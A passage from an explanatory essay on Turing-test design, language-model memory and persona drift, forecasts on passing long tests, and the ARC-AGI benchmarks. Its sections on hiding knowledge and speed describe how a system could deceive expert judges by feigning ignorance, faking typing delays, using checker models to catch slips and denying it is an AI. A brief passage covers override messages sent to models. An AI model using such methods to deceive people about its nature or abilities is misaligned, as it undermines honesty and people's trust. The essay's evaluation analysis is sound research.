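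Dennett compares this to a quick test of whether a city is great, such as whether a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra and see a Rembrandt there on a randomly chosen day. A city that offers both almost certainly offers much else. The inference fails if a small town learns the criteria and buys a Rembrandt. Similarly, Winograd's sentences now appear in so many discussions of AI that a correct answer is no longer informative, and current language models routinely handle new sentences of the same kind.

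Dennett's argument therefore supports the unrestricted test, but not any fixed list of questions. The best questions are those the judge makes up in response to what the witness has just said. If a witness claims to be a nurse, the judge might ask what would go wrong first if the only printer on the ward broke at three in the morning. A good answer requires some knowledge of labels, medication charts and who is still in the building at that hour. The judge must also know enough about hospitals to recognize a good answer, or at least be able to compare it with one from a foil who really is a nurse.

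### Practice with machine-written prose

Some people are far better than others at recognizing machine text, even when they can't ask any questions. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* with 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. For each of these, a language model wrote an article of similar length with the same title and subtitle. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, labelled each one human or machine, and explained each decision in a paragraph. The researchers gave them no training and never told them which answers were right.

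Four of the freelancers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57% of the machine articles in the first batch, but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, so they were close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. A fifth freelancer, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. Together, these five experts identified 93% of the machine articles in that batch and mislabelled 3% of the human ones.

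The experts then read four more batches, in which the machine articles came from other models or the researchers had tried to disguise them. "Humanized" articles came from a model told to avoid the usual signs of machine writing.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | Human articles mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
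| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300. One commercial detection program did about as well, but another caught only 23% of the humanized articles, and a third caught 7%.

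Expert 3 caught nearly every article by the earlier models but was useless against o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This judge relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro wrote more informally than the earlier models. The slang-using character that did so well in the San Diego games would easily fool a judge with this habit.

The non-experts mostly looked for the wrong things. They took any unusual word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". The non-experts also attributed neutral prose to machines and thought people were more likely to write grammatically, although people make more grammatical errors than the models. The experts noticed subtler habits too. For example, journalists tend to repeat "says", while the models kept replacing it with words like "notes" and "explains".

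This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen, who found that frequent chatbot users were not consistently better judges. But frequent chatbot use differs from editing chatbot prose for a living. The non-experts in the study by Russell and colleagues included people who used language models for other purposes, and they also performed close to chance. The kind of text may matter too, since a few short chat messages leave much less room for telltale habits than a whole article.

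Five experts are too few to estimate how well experts do in general, and the models in the study date from 2024. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,800 human judges, who found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's. Judges for a demanding test would need recent practice on models as similar as possible to the one they will question.

### Small differences in a long conversation

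Automatic measurements can detect differences that a reader might miss in a single message. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) uses such measurements in place of a human judge and examines which features of language differ between models and people. It reports a lasting gap in style and emotion, so a model can get the content of a message right and still express feelings differently from a person. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained also used regularities that human readers missed.

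A long test gives the judge more chances to notice such differences. Suppose people use a certain turn of phrase in 10% of their messages and a model uses it in 15%. If messages are independent, a judge needs about 250 of them to tell these rates apart, with the same 5% level and 80% power as before. Even the fifteen-minute San Diego games produced far too few messages to use this clue. A judge who has ten hours with each witness could collect 250 replies at 25 an hour.

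A judge who counts how often each witness uses certain words still needs to know which rate is typical of people. People also have favorite expressions, so a witness who overuses "crucial" could still be a person. Counting words is most useful when the judge has already studied samples from many people and several models, and when several unrelated habits suggest that the same witness is the machine.

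### Clues about intelligence and clues about likeness

A witness who keeps breaking the rules of a new game the judge has explained, or who plans an event that costs twice the budget, has failed at something that requires thought. This kind of clue is the most relevant to intelligence. But some inabilities reflect only the lack of a human body. A machine that can't report what happened to its ring fingers during an experiment is missing a fact about hands, and a person who had lost a hand couldn't do the experiment either.

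Judges can identify a machine just as easily when it shows more ability than a person would. A judge can ask for the same joke in Finnish, Tagalog and Welsh, or move quickly from tax law to organic chemistry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that technical topics in chemistry and physics can help distinguish models from people. Failing the test by knowing too much is not evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

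A well-prepared machine will therefore pretend not to know things, and the judge has to test whether its ignorance is real. Real ignorance is usually consistent. Someone who doesn't know what a mole is in chemistry won't be able to work out a concentration two days later, when the question comes up as part of a cleaning recipe. A machine that claims ignorance one day and gives the right answer on another has failed to keep up the act. Keeping it up takes some ability, since the machine must track what its character knows, but few useful tasks require this skill.

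Style mostly shows how closely a system resembles a person. A system could solve every problem the judge sets and still lose because it wrote "explains" where a person would have written "says". The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues also considered how original or engaging an article was, and a lack of original ideas is arguably an intellectual weakness. But originality is much harder to judge than vocabulary, and many human authors aren't original either.

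French thought the fundamental problem with Turing's game was that it tests for likeness to humans. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals, and where philosophers accept that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would all fail this test. French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but objected that nearly all nonhuman kinds of intelligence would fail. He saw no way to fix the test by banning unfair questions. Questions about analogies, for example, are clearly relevant to intelligence, but the analogies people find natural also depend on the lives they have led.

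Judges may identify a machine because it fails at a task or because it does the task in a way no person would. Organizers can't completely separate these two kinds of evidence, but they can ask judges to record which one they relied on. If most of the correct verdicts were based on failed tasks, the machine probably lacks some ability. Verdicts based on its vocabulary and unusually broad knowledge mainly show that it doesn't resemble a person.

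Judges can also send messages that try to override a model's instructions, a rare but fairly successful tactic in the San Diego games. When such a message works, it reveals a gap in the developer's defenses, which the developer may be able to close without changing how intelligent the system is. An unrestricted test has to allow these messages, but organizers should separately report the verdicts that depended on them.

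### What extra days give a judge

*The flawed Turing test*, an online essay, argues that a pass becomes more convincing as the conversation gets longer and more intricate. It also warns that programs trained on large amounts of data might be so good at language that only long and tedious questioning could expose them. But the judge has to use the extra time for more than small talk.

A judge can cross-check a witness's statements for contradictions. Twenty statements about the witness's life can be compared in 190 pairs, and 100 statements in 4,950. Most of these pairs are unrelated, so the judge should collect facts that bear on each other, such as when a shift starts, how long the drive takes and who brings the children to school. A truthful person's answers mostly fit together without effort. A machine that can reread the conversation can easily repeat what it said on Monday, so a better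 test is to ask on Thursday for something the witness has never mentioned but that follows from three earlier answers.

The judge can also teach the witnesses something new. She might invent a small code or card game, practise it with both of them, then use it again three days later without a reminder and add a rule that conflicts with an old one. People tend to keep the general idea, lose some details and relearn them quickly, so either perfect recall or no recall is a clue that the witness is a machine. A more interesting test is whether the witness applies the lesson to a new problem without being told it is relevant. French thought that general intelligence was better discussed in terms of abilities like this, such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings.

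A test that lasts several days also gives judges time to compare notes. The experts who read the 300 articles were each right between 79% and 96% of the time, but their majority vote was almost never wrong because they tended to make different mistakes. Comparing conversations could help even more when each judge questions a separate copy of the same machine. The copies may tell different judges the same anecdote about a childhood dog or use the same unusual comparison, which two unrelated nurses are very unlikely to do.

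Judges who confer no longer give independent verdicts, and one persuasive judge could mislead the rest. The organizers can avoid this by having the judges seal their verdicts before they compare transcripts, then vote again. The sealed verdicts determine whether the machine passes, and the second vote shows whether a panel can catch a machine that its members missed individually.

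## Could any current system pass over several days?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a Turing test in which expert judges questioned a machine for hours or days, so any answer has to rest on evidence about the separate abilities such a test requires. A commercial chatbot would probably fail within minutes because it would say it was an AI. The same model with a good persona prompt and a memory system would last longer, but experts would probably still identify it within a week. A system built for the test might do much better, but nobody seems to have built one.

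### The longest tests so far

According to Temtsin and colleagues, games in the Loebner Prize lasted 5 to 25 minutes. Their own judges had no time limit but took an average of 14 minutes to identify GPT-4-Turbo. The Finnish games by Segersven and Henttonen lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked few questions. They gave a verdict after each question, for a total of 178 verdicts over 36 games, or about five per game. In the specimen five-day protocol, a judge could get about 250 replies from each witness.

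The Finnish judges became more decisive during a game but hardly more accurate. They were undecided in 24% of running verdicts and 8% of final ones. When they chose, they were right in 49% of running verdicts and 52% of final ones. Five questions may be too few for a game's length to help the judge.

Nobody seems to have run Ng's several-day test of work either.

### How a language model keeps track of a conversation

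Talking to a language model doesn't change it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model builds up a temporary internal record during a session, which the system discards when the session ends. On Tuesday morning the model has no access to Monday's conversation unless the software supplies it again.

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The five-day protocol has 250 questions and 250 replies of up to 1,000 characters each, or at most 500,000 characters. At a typical four characters per token, that is about 125,000 tokens, though real chat messages would be much shorter. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) puts the windows of several well-known models at between 128,000 and a million tokens. A model with one of the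 larger windows could reread the whole five-day conversation before each reply and still have room for documents and photographs.

*Chronos* (2026) describes memory across sessions as harder than memory within one, because the earlier conversations are no longer in the context window. A developer of a Turing test system can mostly avoid this problem by loading the whole transcript every morning. The subtitle of *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) similarly says that ordinary assistants don't need a separate retrieval system for the first 150 conversations.

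A model can still lose a detail that is inside its context window. It generates each word from everything in the window, so one remark from Monday may have little influence among thousands of later words. Uddin and colleagues cite research in which loading a full history often made answers worse.

If a conversation outgrows the context window, the software can replace the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. It has to write the summary before anyone knows what the judge will ask next, so a remark that looked trivial on Monday may be missing when the judge returns to it on Thursday. Summaries also lose wording. One might record that the witness has a brother in Leeds but omit the joke the witness made about him, and the judge may well mention the joke.

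The alternative is external memory, a database that holds the old messages or notes on them. When the judge writes something, the software finds the few stored passages most similar to it and adds them to the context window. This works well for a question like "What was your brother's name again?" but badly when the answer depends on several passages that don't resemble the question. Suppose the judge asks whether the witness could have been home for the plumber at four on Tuesday. The answer depends on when the shift ended, how long the drive takes and who had the car, and none of the messages containing those facts mentions a plumber.

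Tavakoli and colleagues combined these methods. Their software retrieves old passages, always includes the latest messages, and keeps running notes that it compresses to 15,000 tokens whenever they exceed 30,000. It beat the best simpler method by an average of 3.5% to 12.7%, depending on the model. In conversations of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of the five-day test, retrieval added nothing because the notes were enough.

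### How well current systems remember

Many published memory scores are hard to interpret because the benchmarks are weak. One widely used benchmark, LoCoMo, has ten conversations that average 300 turns. *Convomem Benchmark* reports that simple file operations answered 74% of LoCoMo's questions, at least as many as elaborate memory systems did. *Chronos* cites reports of technical errors in LoCoMo and notes that most of its sessions fit in a modern context window. Another benchmark, LongMemEval, comes close to the length of a five-day test. *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as 500 questions about histories of more than 500 turns each. But Uddin and colleagues found that 85% of these questions need evidence from no more than two earlier sessions.

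Tavakoli and colleagues built a harder benchmark, with 100 artificial conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens and 2,000 questions on ten kinds of memory. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against criteria that people had checked. With the conversation in their context windows, four models averaged 0.24 to 0.28 at 100,000 tokens and 0.19 to 0.26 at a million.

The models did worst at noticing when a user contradicted something they had said much earlier. No combination of model, memory method and conversation length scored above 0.06 on this task. A judge could exploit this by mentioning on Monday that she is an only child and on Thursday that her sister is visiting. Many people would ask about the sister, but some would miss the contradiction or be too polite to mention it, so the judge would need several such traps before drawing a conclusion.

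These models were small or are now old (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 4 Maverick), so the scores probably understate what the best current systems can do. Uddin and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates a user whose plans and tastes keep changing while talking to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The simulated week has about 155 sessions of 16 turns, or roughly 2,500 turns, at least five times the 500 messages between a judge and one witness in the five-day test.

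Memora penalizes a system for using outdated facts. The score for one question is

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. If a question involves three current facts and one outdated one, and the answer includes all four, then P = 1, F = 0 and λ = ¼, so the score is 0.75. Uddin and colleagues convert the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

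| System | Remembering, week | Remembering, quarter | Reasoning, week | Reasoning, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| A-Mem (external memory) | 72 | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| LangMem (external memory) | 71 | 39 | 30 | 11 |

The first three systems received as much of the history as fit in their context windows, with no separate memory and no extra reasoning before they answered. Extra reasoning made little difference on these two tasks. External memory greatly improved recall, but even LangMem scored only 30 for combining facts from different sessions. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 reasoning errors by the best memory system, and in all 25 it had not retrieved everything it needed. Of the 25 bad recommendations they examined, 16 relied on a preference the user had since changed.

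All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers. The study did not test the best memory software with the best model, the combination a serious entrant in a Turing test would use.

The benchmark also scores each system against a perfect record, whereas a judge would compare it with a person. A nurse who had exchanged 2,500 messages in a week would forget many of them too, so low scores alone don't mean that a judge would notice anything. A judge could tell more from which facts the system forgets. A person might forget what the judge spent on lunch but would remember that she had changed jobs, while retrieval software can easily find the price of the lunch and miss the job change.

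### Keeping one biography and one manner

Keeping a biography consistent is the easier part of playing a character, because the developer can write the character's life in advance and give it to the machine with every message. The machine then only has to record any details it makes up during the test.

Maintaining a manner of speaking is harder. Researchers call a model's gradual departure from its assigned role persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which models drifted significantly within as few as eight rounds of conversation. The proposed cause is that the original instructions become a shrinking share of the text in the context window, so they influence each reply less. Later studies found the same decline in several kinds of model, and in one study the models eventually returned to their default way of answering. This is the worst direction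 for a machine to drift in a Turing test, because the default is the helpful, well-organized assistant that judges watch for.

But a judge may not notice a drift that researchers can measure. In the longer San Diego games, GPT-5 still seemed human to most judges after about eleven rounds. This doesn't establish whether it could stay in character for 250 rounds.

Most research on long conversations studies whether a model remains a good assistant, which is the opposite of the problem that matters here. *ContextEcho* (2026), for example, tests whether 23 models keep the manner of a helpful programming assistant in coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal activity moves from its usual assistant pattern. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to that pattern when the subject was coding or writing. They moved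 furthest from it when the user worked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

This result could help a machine in a Turing test, since judges ask a lot about feelings and such questions seem to make the machine sound less like an assistant. But sounding less like an assistant does not necessarily make it sound more like a particular nurse from Leeds. It might just become erratic, and judges would easily spot a machine that suddenly wrote about its own nature in an exalted tone.

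The simplest way for developers to reduce drift is to repeat the persona instructions near the end of the model's input, close to the latest message. They can also train the model on the character's speech instead of describing the character. *Point of Order* (2025) compares the two approaches in long simulations of public meetings, and measures how accurately software can attribute each turn to the right speaker. Between early and late turns, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for trained ones. The trained models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce 12 or more about 12% of the time. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and rewards a model during training for staying in character.

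### Learning something from the judge

On Wednesday of the five-day protocol, the judge teaches both witnesses a new game and later changes the rules. A language model "learns" the game by having the rules in its context window. If the software supplies the full transcript on Friday, the model can reread the rules and won't be rusty. If the software has replaced Wednesday's conversation with a summary, the summary may include the fact that they played a card game but omit that red cards stopped counting halfway through.

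Tavakoli and colleagues measured two abilities close to this one, though none of these benchmarks tests it exactly. In conversations of 100,000 tokens, the models scored between 0.28 and 0.43 for continuing to follow an earlier user instruction, and between 0.13 and 0.44 for using the latest version of a fact that had changed. A model with scores like these would often play by the old rules. The ARC-AGI puzzles and games test more directly whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, but not whether it still uses them two days later.

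A strong model could have the opposite problem and improve too quickly. The protocol lets the machine work overnight, so it could play a newly invented game against itself thousands of times and return the next day better at it than anyone else. To look human, it would have to improve only as much as an ordinary person who had thought a little about the game between sessions.

### Hiding knowledge and speed

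A machine can hide its knowledge for a few minutes by following a simple instruction, such as the one that told GPT-4 to be bad at math. Over several days, it needs a consistent account of what its character knows. A developer could list what the character would know from school, work and hobbies, and have a second model check every draft reply against that list, the character's biography and everything the machine has already said.

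This sort of checking has to be extremely reliable, because an error rate that is low enough for a short test can be far too high for a long one. Suppose the machine gives itself away in 1% of its replies, at random. In a fifteen-minute game with eleven replies, it has about a 10% chance of slipping at least once. Over a week with 250 replies, the chance rises to 92%. To have even odds of finishing the week without a slip, it would have to slip less than once in about 360 replies. Human foils also contradict themselves and occasionally know odd things, so a single slip needn't decide the verdict.

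Hiding a system's speed is mainly a job for the software that delivers its messages. At an ordinary typing speed of 200 characters a minute, a person needs a minute and a half to type a 300-character reply, plus time to read the question and think. A delay based only on a message's length, as in the San Diego games, works for small talk but not for a question whose short answer takes some thought. The product of 17 and 24 has three digits, so the software would deliver it almost at once, while most people would need several seconds and some would do the calculation on paper.

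A better system would estimate how long the character would take over each question, and vary the delay as people do when they get distracted or go to make tea. This is ordinary engineering and doesn't require a more intelligent model. A developer could tune the delays with recordings of real people typing.

### Are the models allowed to pretend?

Some developers forbid their models to deceive people about being an AI. Under Anthropic's published constitution, for instance, a Claude model must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human. An off-the-shelf model that follows such a rule will fail a Turing test as soon as the judge asks, no matter how well it could otherwise imitate a human.

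It is unclear how a rule about sincere questions applies to a Turing test. The judge has agreed to a game in which one witness lies, so her question could count as part of the game, like asking an actor on stage whether he is really Hamlet. But she also genuinely wants to know the answer. A developer planning to enter a model would have to settle this first, and a judge could exploit the uncertainty by saying on the third day that she is upset and needs an honest answer.

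A persona prompt can be enough to make a model deny being a machine. In the Canterbury experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's prompt used a single sentence to tell it to do so.

### Three different candidates

The public model, as customers get it, would almost certainly fail a demanding test. Even if no rule required it to disclose that it is an AI, it would answer too fast, too well and in the wrong style. GPT-4.5 lost most of its five-minute games when it was told only to seem human, and an unprompted model wouldn't have even that instruction.

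With a good persona prompt, the full transcript in its context window and realistic delays, a strong model would be hard for ordinary judges to identify. GPT-5 won more than half its fifteen-minute games with less help. Expert judges over five days would be much harder to fool. They could set traps such as the invented sister, wait for slips and look for habits of style that practiced people recognize very reliably. Under the standard best suited to a demanding test, the results would have to show that experts are right less than 60% of the time. A system of this kind seems unlikely to pass, although the published tests include no persona-prompted model newer than ChatGPT 5.2, and the best models have improved since.

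The third candidate is a system that a well-funded team has built to win. It would use a model trained on thousands of real chats by people who resemble its character, with no rule against claiming to be human. Other models would check each draft for contradictions, suspicious knowledge and telltale phrases, and software would control the timing. All of this is feasible today and addresses most of the known weaknesses, but no one knows whether it would work well enough for a week. The checking models may miss the same errors as the model they check, particularly contradictions, and a skilled judge will try things the team didn't anticipate. The team could find many of these problems beforehand by hiring its own experts for practice games.

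No system has passed, partly because nobody has organized the test and there is little commercial reason to build the third candidate. The lack of a pass therefore doesn't show that one is out of reach.

### The forecasts and the state of the bet

Forecasters have mostly expected a machine to pass a long test around the end of the decade. In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was 4 December 2028. By October 2025 it had moved to 10 May 2029, even though the GPT-4.5 result came out in between. The forecasters were very unsure, with the middle 50% of their probability running from November 2026 to October 2033.

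Two related questions have more forecasters and give some indirect evidence. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for a weakly general AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. The first question requires passing a Turing test about as hard as the one for the Loebner silver prize, which meant fooling half the judges in a three-party text game. The second requires passing a two-hour adversarial test, along with other achievements. If the forecasters are consistent, they must give at least even odds that a machine will have passed a test of that kind by November 2030.

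| Date of forecast | Platform | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Metaculus | Long, informed, adversarial test passed | Median December 2028 |
| July 2025 | Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* | Kurzweil wins the bet | 60% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Long, informed, adversarial test passed | Median May 2029 |
| October 2025 | Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* | Machine passes under the bet's rules before 2030 | 85% |
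| November 2025 | Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* | Machine passes under the bet's rules by the end of 2029 | 52% and 55%, in two markets |
| Mid-2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system, including a two-hour adversarial test | Median November 2030 |

The 85% for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet comes from 525 forecasters on Metaculus, where Barnett posted the question. It looks high next to the forecast for the long test, which implies a chance of between 50% and 75% by the end of 2029. Some of the gap makes sense, because the bet's judges and foils needn't know anything about AI, and a panel of three judges gives even a mediocre machine a fair chance of passing by luck. But traders on Manifold, who bet on the same event with play money, put the chance about 30 percentage points lower, so the 85% is weak evidence by itself.

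The headline number in Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test is easy to misread because it is an average year, which a small chance of a very late date pulls upward. One Manifold trader noticed that the headline number was 2031 while the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier.

The bet is still open. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed that the $20,000 would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

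The optimists on Manifold mainly extrapolate from short tests. One trader called GPT-4.5's five-minute result strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would very soon. Another replied that the judges can't have been very sharp, since mistaking the machine for the human more than half the time is worse than chance. The reply is partly right, because experts wouldn't rely on the clues that misled those judges. The optimists' better argument is that engineers can work on the remaining obstacles, such as memory, timing and consistency, one at a time.

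Doubters expect more conversation to favor the judge. Jones and Bergen suggest only that longer tests might be more demanding, but Rahimov and colleagues treat it as established that longer conversations improve judges' accuracy. That overstates the evidence, because the length of a game had no detectable effect in the Canterbury experiment or among the fifteen-minute games. The argument that several days would favor the judge is that a system would have more chances to slip and experts could make use of the extra time, but no experiment has tested either idea.

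Other doubters think the technology may be good enough but that nobody will use it this way. The Manifold commenter who doubts that anyone will train a system to lie so well concludes that Kurzweil should lose under the bet's exact terms, but suggests that the bet might end without a decisive test. Kurzweil could concede because no suitable machine exists, or Kapor could concede because he had come to believe AI systems were intelligent enough, even if none would pretend to be human.

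## What do the ARC-AGI benchmarks measure?

The three ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure how efficiently a test-taker learns to solve problems it hasn't seen before. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first one in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he later founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the series. None of the benchmarks involves a conversation or a human judge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) dismisses the Turing test as a distraction because it relies on unreliable judges, who have no clear definition of intelligence, to measure it.

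### Why skill isn't enough

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so when a person plays it well, we can assume that they learned to and could have learned many other things the same way. We can't assume this of a chess program, because its developers may have written chess knowledge into it or let it practise on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score on a fixed task doesn't show how well the system learns. The only exception he allows is a task that consists of learning new skills across a broad range.

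Chollet gives the same answer to a common complaint from AI researchers, that critics deny a task requires thinking as soon as a machine can do it. He thinks this complaint confuses a process with its product. The researchers used their intelligence to create the chess program, but the finished program need not have any.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to go beyond that experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. He offers this definition as a useful basis for building benchmarks, not as the only valid one.

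### The structure of the formula

Chollet also gives the definition as a formula. Simplified, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The value is the importance we attach to a task, and the skill is the level that counts as solving it. "Expected" means an average over the courses of training the system might go through. Courses that don't lead to the required skill count as zero, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score.

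Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty as shares of the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share that the system's initial knowledge already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing when we combine the system's initial knowledge with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

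One of Chollet's examples shows why the shortest program that fits the training examples may fail on new ones. A learner is told that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The very short rule that only positive numbers are "true" fits both, but it mislabels the next number, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right.

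Suppose a hypothetical system has priors of 0.4 and needs experience of 0.3 to learn a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.3. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.43. A system with the same priors that needs twice the experience gets 0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.30. A system that already contained the whole solution would get zero, however well it performed, because the task would require no generalization from it.

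Nobody can score a real AI system this way, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. The benchmarks apply the idea indirectly, with new tasks that require little prior knowledge and offer only a few examples. *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on whether systems can reuse the rules they infer, applies the terms to a single grid puzzle by treating the examples as the experience and the rule inferred from them as the skill.

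But the score on a grid benchmark is the percentage of tasks solved, with no deduction for what a system knew beforehand. A system trained on a million similar puzzles would get the same credit for a correct answer as one that had never seen a colored grid, although Chollet's formula would give the first system a much lower score.

### Core knowledge

Every test assumes some knowledge, and Chollet wanted to assume only what people have from birth or very early childhood. Psychologists call this core knowledge. His list for the grid puzzles has four parts:

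- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact.
- Some processes have a goal, such as a line that finds its way around obstacles.
- Small quantities, up to about ten, can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, enlarged, connected, or inside one another.

The puzzles use no words, pictures of real things or facts about the world. The ARC-AGI-3 games do rely on basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and on the idea that some objects act with intent, but the designers avoided letters, numerals and even conventions such as green meaning "go".

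Chollet concedes that scientists haven't settled which knowledge is innate, so the tasks may not capture it correctly. Players also use more than core knowledge. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, had people think aloud while they played the ARC-AGI-3 games. In 37 of 144 successful plays, the player drew an analogy with something outside the game. One thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and gave up the idea when it didn't work. Such analogies may help or mislead, but they suggest that people who have played many video games bring different knowledge to the tasks than people who haven't.

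### ARC-AGI-1: a rule from a few examples

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must produce the output, including its height and width. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colors.

The following task is invented, but its rule resembles one in Chollet's paper. Cells not listed in the table are black, and the blue cells stay where they are.

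| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red cell in column 1, blue cell in column 6 of the same row | Red cell in column 5 |
| 2 | Red cell in column 7, blue cell in column 3 of the same row | Red cell in column 4 |
| 3 | Red cell in row 1, blue cell in row 5 of the same column | Red cell in row 4 |

After the first example, the rule could be that the red cell moves four places right, that it always goes to column 5, or that it moves until it touches the blue cell. In the second example, the red cell moves three places left and stops in column 4, which rules out the first two ideas. The third example shows that the movement can be vertical. The remaining rule is that the red cell moves in a straight line toward the blue cell and stops on contact.

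The test grid has eight rows and five columns, and row 8 is all blue. Three red cells, in columns 2 and 3 of row 1 and column 2 of row 2, form an upside-down L. Every red shape in the examples was a single cell, but most people would see these three touching cells of the same color as one object and move them together. The L then moves down five rows, until its lowest cell is in row 7, just above the blue row. If each red cell moved separately, the one in column 3 would also drop to row 7, and the L would lose its shape.

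The answer is therefore a grid of eight rows and five columns with blue in all of row 8, red in columns 2 and 3 of row 6 and column 2 of row 7, and black everywhere else. All 40 cells must be right to get any credit. The examples don't strictly prove that the L moves in one piece. Chollet originally gave test-takers three tries, partly because some tasks are slightly ambiguous.

### ARC-AGI-2: several rules at once

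ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original benchmark but harder tasks. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain a flaw in the original. In the first public competition, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. The entries mostly used brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the examples. About half the tasks could therefore reward computing power more than the ability to form abstract ideas.

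Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single rule, such as "objects fall down". In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize several colored objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up, so the test-taker has to work through them in order. Other ARC-AGI-2 tasks have rules that change with the context, or symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out from the examples.

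The difference in difficulty for people is less clear. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and five minutes for ARC-AGI-2. Other measurements don't support a tenfold gap. The ARC-AGI-2 testers took 2.7 minutes per completed task on average. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) found that online workers spent more than four minutes per attempt on the easier public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and almost seven on the harder ones. Those workers may have been slower with the drawing tools, or less motivated, so their times aren't directly comparable with the testers' times.

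### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Unlike the grid puzzles, which present all the relevant information at once, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, requires the test-taker to find it. The benchmark consists of 135 simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. A player has up to five keys to press and can also undo a move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these actions. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. An AI system is told which actions are available and to try to win, but not what counts as winning.

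In *TU93*, one of the public games, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. It shows the four abilities that the foundation wants to test:

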